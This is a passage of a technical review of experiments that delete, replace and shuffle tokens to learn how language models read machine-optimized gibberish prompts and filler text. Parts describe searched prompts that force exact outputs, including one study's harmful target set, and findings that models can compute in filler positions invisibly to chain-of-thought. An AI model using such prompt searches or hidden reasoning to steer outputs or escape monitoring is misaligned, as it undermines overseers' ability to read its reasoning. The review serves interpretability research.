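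Word type is a more serious problem because it could produce the difference by itself. All the digits in Carly's string come from the original problem. If a model doing arithmetic is sensitive to digits in general, original tokens will score higher on average, even if original words like "collected" matter no more than "dinner".

Results from Chen and colleagues give good reason to expect such a sensitivity. Hiding every letter in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on mathematics problems raised its accuracy from 91% to 96%, while hiding every digit reduced it to zero. Part of that drop was inevitable because the answers were whole numbers, so hiding the digits also hid the answer. But hiding only the answer left accuracy at 73%, so the model was using the other numbers as well.

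Function words matter much less in arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues suppressed common words such as "the" and "and" in questions given to Qwen-3.5-4B. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.5% on school arithmetic but fell from 60.4% to 57.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The original group in the removal experiment probably contains both very important digits and fairly unimportant function words, which a single curve for the whole group doesn't separate.

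### Other models and other scrambled text

The removal experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published replication on unnatural strings. Results from other models would be useful, because models differ in how accurately they answer questions about unreadable text. In the compression experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a Claude model answered 94.9% of questions correctly from the original documents, 94.4% from texts compressed by GPT-5.4, and 76.6% from texts compressed by a Kimi model. Larger models were not reliably better. On texts compressed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters lost 14 points, and one with 27 billion lost 11. Zhu and colleagues didn't remove tokens to find out which ones each model used.

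Training also changes how well a model handles unnatural strings. Duan and colleagues trained four models on solutions to arithmetic problems written either in plain English or as unnatural strings. On new unnatural problems, the models averaged 21% after training on plain English and 32% after training on unnatural strings. Handling these strings therefore takes more than picking out familiar words. The models may have learned which kinds of token to disregard, or how to interpret the foreign words and fragments that the search tends to use. A removal test before and after training could distinguish these explanations.

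*Word Form Matters* contains the closest thing to a removal test on another kind of scrambled text. It scrambled the inner letters of long words, replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores, and compared the model's hidden state at the end of each scrambled word with its state for the correctly spelled word. By the last layer, the cosine similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were out of place, and about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing all the context made little difference. The experiment used Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters and 7,556 passages.

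A model may recognise `sust "able` from its letters alone, but recognising words isn't enough to work out how they fit together. For example, a model can identify "7", "5" and "14" and still fail to match the right number to the seastar.

*Word Form Matters* also tested whether a lower similarity between hidden states went with a larger KL divergence between the model's predictions. It almost always did when the two versions of a word differed greatly in how scrambled they were. Duan and colleagues report no such comparison for their distances, though it would have strengthened their experiment.

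### A better experiment

A better test would put a question after each string and measure how much deleting each token changes the log-probability of the correct answer. Simple questions would work best, such as how many arms the seastar has. If the model uses "14" as a fact about the seastar, deleting it should have a large effect on that question and very little on a question about how many starfish Carly collected. A token that scores equally high for both questions is probably affecting the model more generally.

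Before seeing any scores, the tester should sort the tokens into three groups: words from the original text, altered or translated versions of those words, and unrelated tokens. Comparisons across groups should use tokens of the same type at similar distances from the end of the string. Carly's string has no unrelated numbers, but the tester could replace an added token with one. If deleting a meaningless "9" changes the answer as much as deleting "14", the model is reacting to digits rather than to the facts of the problem.

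The tester should also check the results of single removals with larger deletions. Deleting all the added tokens leaves only the surviving original words, in the order they appear in the string. Duan and colleagues made such strings to study word order but didn't report how well models answered questions from them. If accuracy stayed the same, the added tokens would be pure noise. If it fell to the level of the shuffled text, the models would need at least some of them. The tester should also try many random orders of the same words to see how much a lucky arrangement contributes.

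Researchers should run the same removal test on the shuffled words with random tokens mixed in. The original words would probably score higher than the random tokens there too. If the margin were just as large, the published result would be evidence about how models treat ordinary words among random tokens, not about unnatural strings in particular.

Finally, the results should cover several current models and include a measure of how much the scores of original and added tokens overlap. A simple choice is the probability that a randomly chosen original token outscores a randomly chosen added token from the same string. It is 50% if the two groups' scores don't differ and 100% if every original token outscores every added one. At 95%, the high-scoring tokens in an unknown string would be a fairly reliable list of its original words, provided the added tokens didn't greatly outnumber them.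 At 65%, the average difference could still be statistically significant, but the list would include many added tokens.

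## Sorting the tokens of machine-generated prompts by what they do

Duan and colleagues sorted tokens by origin, which works only when an unreadable string began as a readable sentence. A machine-generated prompt has no original sentence, because the search for it starts from the continuation that the prompt should produce. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the tokens of such prompts by the effect of deleting or replacing them.

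One of their prompts is `pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry "`, where the question mark stands for a hard-to-print character. The open model Pythia-6.9B continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." It writes the same sentence after a readable prompt that has a critic from Slant Magazine, the word "wrote," and an opening quotation mark.

### How they made and tested the prompts

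Rakotonirina and colleagues took fragments of Wikipedia articles and let the model continue each one with greedy decoding, up to the end of the sentence or 25 tokens. They discarded continuations that resembled the article's real text, since the model might have memorised it. For each remaining continuation y, they searched for ten tokens x that minimise −log P(y | x). The search ran for up to 50 rounds, each trying 256 single-token swaps and keeping the best one. They used only prompts that made the model reproduce y word for word. The search is slow, and it produced 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, with continuations of 8.4 tokens on average.

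They then ran three tests:

1. Delete tokens greedily for as long as some deletion leaves the continuation identical. If several deletions do, pick one of them at random.
2. In the shortened prompt, replace each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile, the text collection that Pythia learned from.
3. Shuffle the shortened prompt ten times, either moving every token or keeping the last one in place.

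The replacement test alone takes about 17 million continuations, because 208 prompts with about eight tokens each get 10,000 replacements per token.

### Four roles

| Role | If one deletes it | If one replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prunable token | The continuation stays the same | Not tested, because pruning has already removed it |
| Filler | The continuation changes | Many unrelated tokens keep the continuation the same |
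| Keyword | The continuation changes | Only a few tokens work, and most are related in meaning |
| Last token | The continuation nearly always changes | Almost nothing else works |

#### Prunable tokens

Pruning shortened 73.2% of the prompts, and these lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average. Across all 208 prompts, the average loss was 1.9 tokens, or about 19%. The film prompt lost half its tokens, leaving `pulls Ryan critics embry "`.

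We should expect some useless tokens, since this search doesn't reward shorter prompts either. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that longer prompts only contained more of them, while prompts of fewer than ten tokens usually failed to produce the continuation. The 19% therefore depends partly on the length they chose. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar symbols made up 46.6% of the pruned tokens but 24.1% of those that stayed.

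Changing the objective can make the prompts readable. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) added the probability of the prompt itself to the objective, which favours fluent text, and allowed their search to insert and delete tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the prompts were much more readable, but the answers were slightly less probable. They didn't test which tokens in either kind of prompt could be deleted.

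#### Fillers and keywords

After pruning, 76.4% of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median was 15 substitutes per token, but the mean was 302.8 because a minority of tokens had very many. Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with many substitutes "fillers" and tokens with few substitutes "keywords". Their illustrations use a cutoff of 50 substitutes, but the numbers form a scale, so any exact cutoff is a convention.

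Keywords can usually be replaced with words that have related meanings. "Irish" could replace "Ireland" in one prompt, and "Iran" could replace "Tehran" in another. Some substitutes were more loosely related, such as "then" for "before". The substitutes for fillers were mostly digits, word fragments and pieces of names, such as "Moore" and "Smith". Words and word-like tokens had a median of 9 substitutes, while symbols and other non-linguistic tokens had a median of 73.5.

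A filler may still need a particular sort of token in its place, since even 303 substitutes are only 3% of the 10,000 candidates. A token with 51 substitutes, just over the threshold for a filler, can be replaced by only about 0.5% of them. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest, for example, that digits replace one another where the model needs some quantity or date but not a specific one.

#### Word order

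To measure how much a continuation changed, they used BLEU, a score that researchers designed for machine translation. It finds what share of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the new text also occur in the reference text. It then takes the geometric mean of these four shares:

BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

In one case, replacing a token changed "is transferred to the surrounding water." to "is transferred to the surface of the liquid." If the full stop counts as a word, the new text shares 5 of its 9 words, 3 of its 8 word pairs, 2 of its 7 triples and 1 of its 6 four-word sequences with the old one, which gives a BLEU score of 0.32. Identical texts score 1, and Rakotonirina and colleagues treat a score below 0.2 as a strong change.

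Shuffling all the tokens gave an average BLEU of 0.03, and shuffling all but the last gave 0.06. The difference is statistically significant, but in both cases almost nothing of the continuation remained. This surprised Rakotonirina and colleagues, who had expected the earlier tokens to work in any order. They suggest that some neighbouring tokens belong together, like the pieces of a word. When a pair of neighbours also occurred in the Pile, the order in the prompt was the more common one 60.5% of the time. This supports their suggestion only modestly, since chance would give about 50%.

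Earlier machine-generated prompts were also sensitive to token order. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) studied such prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one test set, shuffling the prompt tokens lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, compared with a drop of only about two points for readable prompts.

#### The last token

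Pruning almost never removed the last token, and replacing it with almost any other token made the continuation unrecognizable. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside these prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair that joins the prompt's last token to the continuation's first is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. The film prompt, for example, ends with a quotation mark, which the critic's sentence can follow naturally. Another prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they", and the model continues "attack the body's own tissues."

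*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), an earlier paper by Rakotonirina and others, found the same pattern in BERT, which reads in both directions. The pattern may not depend only on Pythia reading from left to right, with the last token as the most recent. The prompts had five tokens and led up to a blank that the model had to fill with a fact. Deleting the last token lowered accuracy far more than deleting any other. Ishibashi and colleagues print a prompt of this type that asks for a person's native language and has "speaks proper" directly before the blank. Being next to the answer may therefore matter as much as coming last.

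### Ordinary prompts lose even more tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues also pruned the Wikipedia fragments that had led to the continuations. More than 99.5% could be shortened, and on average they lost 23.8 of 39.0 tokens, or 61%. Ninety-five percent of the fragments lost at least one of their last ten tokens, so the losses weren't limited to distant context. One fragment ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury." It produced the same continuation after pruning removed "the Government for".

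The result shows that ordinary prose contains much more than a model needs to produce the next few words, and that the model can often produce the same words from an ungrammatical fragment. It doesn't show that the model fails to use three-fifths of its input, because pruning only finds one shorter text that is enough to produce about eight tokens. Some of the deleted tokens may just have repeated what is left, and others would have affected the output a few sentences later.

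Removing whole classes of words is more harmful. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that accuracy fell consistently when researchers removed all punctuation and basic function words, most clearly on questions about small facts in long texts. Accuracy fell even when they removed only the tokens GPT-4o judged safe to remove. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing every "the" had almost no effect, but removing every "a" made answers worse.

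A token's part of speech is a poor guide to whether a prompt can lose it. Rakotonirina and colleagues most often pruned function words and punctuation from ordinary text, but in a small sample of prompts in *DiffuMask* (2026), the pruned text had roughly the same mix of parts of speech as the original. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that pruning prompts made of worked examples can improve a model's performance, so some tokens are harmful.

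The Wikipedia fragments kept about 15 tokens after pruning, while the machine-generated prompts kept about 8 for the same continuations. The search had packed the necessary information into fewer tokens with less redundancy, which helps explain why machine-generated prompts are often easier to break than plain ones.

### Can people pick out the important tokens?

*Evil twins are not that evil* reports that its four authors labelled 1,971 tokens from their prompts as important or unimportant for the continuation. Tokens labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes. For those labelled unimportant, the paper's text gives a median of 15, but its detailed results give 35. The 15 is probably a slip, because it is also the median for all tokens. Either way, the labels match the replacement test reasonably well, even when words and symbols are considered separately.

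All four labellers agreed on 63.3% of a subset of 50 tokens, and at least three agreed on 89.8%. If they had labelled by tossing coins, the expected figures would have been 12.5% and 62.5%.

The experiment's weakness is that the researchers saw the continuation before they labelled the tokens. Anyone who knows that the output is about the Greek Orthodox Church will mark "Greece" as important. The experiment shows that the researchers could recognise a connection between prompt and output afterwards, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted the output or found the keywords without seeing it. They had also designed the study, so they may have known what to look for. In a stronger test, outsiders would label the tokens using only the prompt.

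### Why other tests made the prompts look fragile

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that make chat versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna produce a given sentence. Removing or replacing a single random token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. They report these figures only for their four sets of target sentences combined. Three sets contain ordinary text from Wikipedia, news headlines and work emails, and the fourth contains harmful text.

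This is compatible with the finding that 73% of prompts can lose a token, because Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for any token that could be removed, while Cherepanova and Zou deleted one at random. If about 19% of tokens are prunable, a random deletion should break roughly 81% of prompts. This is only an estimate, because each deletion during pruning can affect the next. The Pythia prompts may even be the more fragile of the two sets.

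Both studies also counted an output as a success only if the target appeared word for word, although Cherepanova and Zou allowed more text after it. In an example from Rakotonirina and colleagues, changing one token turned "the American Revolutionary War" into "the Revolutionary War", which counts as a failure even though the meaning is the same.

In an appendix to *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou measured success again for the unaltered prompts, this time accepting any output that a text-similarity model scored as very close in meaning to the target. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, success rose from 40% to 51% on Wikipedia sentences, from 29% to 32% on headlines and from 20% to 27% on emails. Most outputs either matched the target exactly or were clearly different. If altered prompts behave in the same way, requiring an exact match accounts for some of the failures but not most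 of them.

They also report that removing all punctuation broke 97% of the prompts. This is weak evidence that punctuation has a special role, because removing it all usually deletes several tokens at once, and changing any two tokens was enough to break more than 90% of the prompts.

#### Replacing tokens with a placeholder

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that lead to the same range of responses as a plain instruction, rather than to one fixed continuation. They suspected that a few tokens drove the output and that the rest could be ignored. To check, they replaced each of the first six tokens with the "unknown" token and measured the KL divergence between the responses before and after. The replacements generally changed the responses more for machine-generated prompts than for plain ones. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few tokens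 in the machine-generated prompts could be replaced with no effect.

This test can't detect fillers. If a token has 15 substitutes among 10,000, a single replacement chosen in advance will almost certainly not be one of them, and if it has 303, the replacement will fail 97% of the time. The test can't detect prunable tokens either, because it replaces tokens instead of deleting them, and a placeholder can disturb a model more than a deletion. KL divergence also registers small shifts in probability that wouldn't change a greedy continuation.

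However, these choices don't explain why plain prompts degraded less, because Melamed and colleagues treated both kinds of prompt the same way. The more likely reason is that plain text has more redundant tokens. Their result is therefore consistent with the four roles. Most tokens in a machine-generated prompt matter, but many of them can still be replaced if one tries enough alternatives.

Their shuffling results differ between model families. In the Pythia models, shuffling changed the responses to plain prompts more than the responses to machine-generated ones. In Mistral, it changed the responses to machine-generated prompts more, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference. Rakotonirina and colleagues' BLEU scores were close to zero for both kinds of prompt, so they could hardly have shown such a difference.

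#### When one token outweighs the rest

A later removal test suggests almost the opposite. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted one token at a time and measured the resulting KL divergence in 17 open models and a small one they had trained on children's stories. One token in each prompt usually had a far larger effect than the others, and the token with the largest effect was a punctuation mark more often than any other type. Plain prompts showed the same pattern.

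For example, the story model received a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie" and ends "glanced dancers." Deleting the full stop gave a score of 16.23, compared with 2.75 for "Bee" and 0.74 for "dancers". Without the full stop, the model may continue the sentence instead of starting a new one, so the high score doesn't necessarily mean that the full stop carries information about the story.

Melamed and colleagues say the lower-ranked tokens have minimal influence and compare them to fillers. But deleting a filler changes the text, and 0.74 is small only compared with 16.23. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.74 means a typical response becomes about half as likely, which can easily be enough to change a continuation that has to match word for word.

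### Chat models and newer models

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models. They could shorten just 27% of 104 prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one trained to follow instructions, and removed an average of 0.4 of the ten tokens per prompt. The share of prompts they could shorten was 60% for OLMo-7B, which has no such training, and 86% for Pythia-12B.

OLMo-7B-Instruct doesn't generally need every token, since 54% of the tokens in its ordinary prompts could still be removed. Perhaps it is harder to make an instruction-trained model produce an exact sentence from gibberish, so successful prompts have to use all ten positions, but results from one model aren't enough to tell.

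The last token of the prompt may also matter less in a chat. Pythia continues directly from the prompt, but chat software usually adds a marker to close the user's turn, which separates the last token from the answer. None of these studies tests whether the last token keeps its special role in a chat.

There seem to be no published tests of this kind on current models. The models in the deletion experiments date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters. The search needs access to a model's gradients and a lot of computation. Even for Pythia-1.4B, finding the prompts took about 600 hours of GPU time, and the pruning, replacement and shuffling took another 1,500.

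Finding the prompts on a small open model and testing them on a newer one would take less computation. When Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts that they had found using Vicuna to GPT-4, 62 of the answers received the top rating for answering the original instruction. If a prompt also works on a closed model, a tester can run the deletion and replacement tests there, because both need only the text that the model generates.

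## Checking whether an influential token carries meaning

A removal score shows that a model's output depends on a token, but not whether the token's meaning helps determine the answer. If the model uses "20%" in the GoldMine string as the size of the price rise, changing it to "35%" should change the answer to 35%. A full stop can have just as large a score because it makes the model start a new sentence, whatever the text before it is about.

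Three groups of experiments show why a tester shouldn't assume that an influential token carries meaning. In the oldest, models gave the same answers without almost all the words that people would need. In the others, words or whole passages unrelated to the question strongly affected the models.

### Remainders that make no sense to people

If low-scoring words are unimportant, deleting them should leave the words that carry the meaning. Feng, Wallace and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). One network answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD test set), one answered questions about a picture (VQA), and one judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The researchers repeatedly deleted low-scoring words from the question or the second sentence as long as the network's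 prediction stayed the same. They left the paragraph, picture or first sentence intact.

Often only one or two words remained. One paragraph described how Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor IV for experiments in Colorado Springs. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task, all of which the networks had answered correctly.

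| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy, full text (%) | People's accuracy, shortened text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| Sentence follows | 1.5 | 76 | 28 |
| Sentence neither follows nor contradicts | 1.5 | 55 | 53 |
| Sentence contradicts | 1.5 | 76 | 61 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |

The 1.5-word figure is an average over all three kinds of sentence pair, and the paragraph scores give partial credit for overlapping answers. Other workers compared each shortened text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the network's version 42% to 62% of the time, so it looked almost random to them.

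Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since training had never taught the networks to be unsure about text that supports no answer. To fix this, they trained the networks further on the shortened texts, rewarding them for spreading their probability over many answers. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, and the average shortened question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on shortened paragraph questions rose from 32% to 52%. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

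The experiment shows that "did" was enough to get the answer, but not that the network relied on "did" when it read the full question. The network still had the paragraph, and "Colorado Springs experiments" may have been its default answer to any question about it. A tester can check for default answers by asking the question with the noisy string removed entirely. If the model still answers correctly, the tokens that survive pruning are weak evidence of how it reads the string.

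#### What happens with generative models

Later models also keep their output after heavy deletion. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in ordinary text without changing the next few words the model predicted. But the remaining text isn't always nonsense. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a prompt containing worked examples of turning a programming request into numbered constraints and a logical formula. They used six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two randomness settings. They counted a deletion as harmless only if the model still produced the right formulas for two new pairs of requests in both of two runs.

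On average, 65.3% of the characters could be removed (range 38.4% to 87.3%), including the general instructions and most of the prose. The labels, constraints and formulas tended to remain, and a person could still identify the task from them.

The required output probably explains much of the difference from the 2018 results. A network that chooses among three labels can keep its choice by chance or because it is biased toward one label. A model is much less likely to produce several correct formulas in an unusual notation without examples of it. Alfageeh and colleagues studied only one prompt, so this explanation needs more tests, but it suggests that someone pruning an unreadable prompt should require an answer that is hard to guess.

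Deleting tokens can even improve a prompt. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, InstructGPT solved 81.5% of a set of arithmetic problems when instructed to solve them step by step and make sure of the answer. Pruning the instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised accuracy to 86.7%. The paper reports that existing methods for scoring tokens did not reliably identify which ones to prune. The model did better without words such as "this" and "to be", even though they had meaning for a reader.

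### Words that steer a model's reasoning

Jiang and colleagues looked for influential words that contribute little to an argument. They had four models write out their reasoning on 100 questions from each of three test sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each word of the reasoning, they deleted the earlier words one at a time, and called a word a pivot word if deleting it changed the most likely next token. They then showed the same model its reasoning with the pivot word marked, and asked whether deleting that word would change the next word.

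The correct answer was always yes, but depending on the model and test set, the two Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, and the two Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. Larger models in the same family did not reliably do better.

To check whether these words were irrelevant, three of the researchers labelled 150 pivot words for which Qwen-3.5-4B had answered no. They judged 87% to be superfluous to that step of the reasoning. They didn't know which test set a word came from, but each word received only one label, so the labels don't show how often the researchers would have disagreed. The 87% also needs to be compared with the rate for other words, because if people would call most words in a chain of reasoning superfluous, including those with no influence, it reveals little about pivot words in particular.

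GPT-5.6, a Gemini model and human judges answered the same question about pivot words from GSM8K, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with the models' own (Cohen's kappa was 0.55 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Outsiders therefore tended to make the same mistakes, so the models' wrong answers don't show a special lack of self-knowledge. It seems to be hard for anyone to see a word's influence by reading the text.

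#### Two weaknesses in the measurements

Some pivot words may have had very little influence, because the definition sets no minimum gap between the top two tokens. It therefore includes near-ties like the earlier "and" example, where the leading word was ahead by only 2.3 percentage points. Answering that deleting such a word changes nothing is wrong, but it isn't a serious misjudgement if the top two words were almost equally likely.

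A second version of the test avoids this problem by deleting words from the original prompt and counting only those whose removal changes the log-probability of the whole response by at least 0.1 nats per token. The models still labeled between 9.1% and 68.0% of these words irrelevant. With a stricter threshold of 0.5 nats, the highest rate, for Qwen-3.5-4B on TruthfulQA, fell from 68.0% to 29.4%, though only 17 words met it. The larger Qwen model's rate on GSM8K rose from 38.5% to 44.2%.

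However, the question in this version is leading. According to the prompt, numbers are almost always necessary and common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and its examples follow the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try a more neutral prompt. The question is also specifically about whether the response uses the word's value, quantity or specific meaning. The correct answer can be no even when deleting the word changes the response a lot, so there may be no contradiction.

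The two versions have different weaknesses, and both found many influential words that the models had labeled irrelevant. This is fairly good evidence that influential words often seem irrelevant, but weaker evidence that models misidentify what influences their output.

#### Suppressing the influential words

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues tested how removing one prompt word's direct influence affects accuracy. They zeroed the word's stored keys and values and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

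| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| Most influential word of any kind | 44.2 | 67.9 |
| Most influential word judged necessary | 71.7 | 82.0 |
| Most influential word judged irrelevant | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Another word judged irrelevant, chosen at random | 75.6 | 87.0 |

A tester thus can't tell from a high score alone whether the model needs a word or does better without it. Suppressing words of the first kind lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's performance by up to 28 points, while suppressing the second kind raised it by 9.

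Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between 44.2% and 81.2% mainly to the model's judgments of relevance, but the figures don't quite fit that explanation. The model judges each word either necessary or irrelevant, so suppressing the most influential word of any kind should give the same answer as one of the next two procedures in the table, which suppress the most influential word in each group. For Qwen-3.5-4B, those procedures got 28.3% and 18.8% of the questions wrong, so suppressing the most influential word of any kind should get at most 47.1% wrong, but it got 55.8% wrong. The likely reason is a "numeric guard" that the paper mentions in another comparison, which seems to keep numbers off the list of candidates. If so, much of the drop to 44.2% comes from suppressing numbers, and a simple rule against suppressing them would have prevented those errors.

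The gain to 81.2% also has more than one possible explanation. Many of the suppressed words came from the standard instructions around each question, including "sentences", "final", "concise" and "short". These words carry meaning because they tell the model how to answer. Suppressing "concise" might make a model write out more steps and so make fewer mistakes. Comparing response lengths before and after suppression would show whether this happened. Without that comparison, the result is better evidence that the words were influential than that they were meaningless.

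### The same text after every question

The word "concise" gives the model some information, but researchers have also improved answers with text unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. This "filler text" is the same for every question, unlike the fillers in machine-generated prompts, so it can't contain information about any particular answer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early chatbots, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with and without filler tokens. Results differ for newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% when filler came before the answer.

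Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, lists of animals and the word "pause" repeated. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The table shows some results with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler, on 1,000 problems per task.

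| Model | Multiplication, without and with filler (%) | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 → 81.8 | 45.8 → 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 → 65.8 | 31.5 → 40.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 → 97.0 | 51.0 → 61.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 → 77.9 | 34.5 → 32.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 → 69.2 | 11.0 → 9.7 |

The largest published gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, isn't reliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

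Filler can also sharply reduce accuracy. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Deleting the list of animals would restore about 90 points, a large removal effect for text unrelated to multiplication.

#### What the model does with the filler

Some models seem to use the extra positions to work on the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on problems with a hidden intermediate step, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these sums from 54% to about 72%, and on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On the sums, filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less.

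They then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. This raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's predictions for the second question, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. The dots were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from what the model had stored at those positions while reading the question.

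Deleting any token, not just a dot, can therefore remove both the token's own meaning and whatever the model had gathered at that position from earlier text. A meaningless fragment late in an unnatural string could score high because the model has combined several earlier facts there.

Filler can also help in other ways. On multiplication without solved examples, filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those positions had no access to the question, so the model can't have been working on it there. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how attention is distributed or shift the positions of later tokens.

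In both studies, filler helped only when it came after the question. Duan and colleagues put their unnatural strings before the question, so extra computation on the question probably doesn't explain the high scores of some tokens that their search added.

### Four checks for a high-scoring token

A tester can learn more about a token by trying several changes to it, some of which would matter more to a reader than others. Suppose the question is how much the share price changed, and "20%" and "png" both have high removal scores in the GoldMine string. The table shows what to expect if the model uses "20%" as the size of the change but depends only on there being some token where "png" is.

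| Check | "20%" | "png" |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a synonym | "Twenty percent" gives the same answer | "JPEG" works no better than an unrelated token |
| Substitute an unrelated token | "35%" changes the answer to 35%, and "oak" makes the model unsure | Many tokens give the same answer |
| Move the token | The answer usually stays at 20% | The output changes as if the token were missing |
| Ask another question | Little effect on naming the company | Similar effect on many questions |

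#### Substitute a synonym

Replacing a token with a synonym is informative mainly when compared with replacing it with an unrelated token. If "twenty percent" and "oak" both preserve the answer, the answer doesn't depend on the meaning of "20%". If neither does, the model may depend on the exact characters, or the synonym may have disturbed the string in another way, such as by taking up more tokens. A translation can also serve as the replacement, since the search itself sometimes used foreign words. Words like "and" rarely have good synonyms, but a comma or an ampersand can often replace them.

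#### Substitute an unrelated token

The most informative substitute is a token of the same type with different content, such as another percentage or another company's name. If the answer changes to match, the model is using the token's content. A matching change is much stronger evidence of this than a fall in the probability of the old answer, which could have many causes.

Testing whether a token only fills a place requires trying many substitutes. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that, on average, about 3% of the vocabulary would work. At that rate, ten random substitutes would include a working one only 26% of the time, while a hundred would include one 95% of the time.

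#### Move the token

Baherwani and colleagues' experiments include an example of this check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on multiplication without filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4% with the same filler before it, so the filler's position mattered more than the words themselves.

For other tokens, position can be part of the meaning. In the problem about Carly's starfish, moving "14" from the seastar to the number of starfish she collected should change the answers because the model treats it as a quantity. The tester therefore has to check the new answer. If it has Carly collecting 14 starfish, the model has treated the number as content. If it is unrelated, the move may just have broken up a group of fragments that belonged together. Avoiding the last position also helps, because almost any change there has a large effect.

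#### Repeat with another question

The earlier suggestion to ask two different questions about Carly's starfish applies to any token that seems to state a fact. A token that matters equally for every question could be an instruction, like "concise" in the prompts that Jiang and colleagues used. An instruction has meaning even though it isn't about the subject of any question, and the tester can check whether the change in the output fits it. Deleting "concise" should make the answers longer, and replacing it with "detailed" should make them longer still.

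## Working out what an unreadable prompt says

The four checks above show what a single token contributes. Someone facing a whole unreadable prompt also needs a reading, meaning a plain-language version of the prompt, and a way to test whether that reading is right. It makes sense to work in this order:

1. Confirm that the model uses the prompt. Run the model with the prompt, without it, and with the same number of random tokens in its place. If the answers are the same each time, there is nothing to read.
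2. Score the tokens by removal and prune those the answers don't depend on, rescoring after each deletion. Keep the full prompt for the later steps, because a token that is useless for one question may matter for another.
3. Try many substitutes for each remaining token to separate the keywords from the fillers.
4. Write at least two plain readings that fit the keywords and the outputs.
5. Compare the outputs of each reading with those of the full prompt.
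6. Change one keyword in a reading and record the new output. Then make the same change in the unreadable prompt and see whether its output changes in the same way.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure.

### Finding a plain reading

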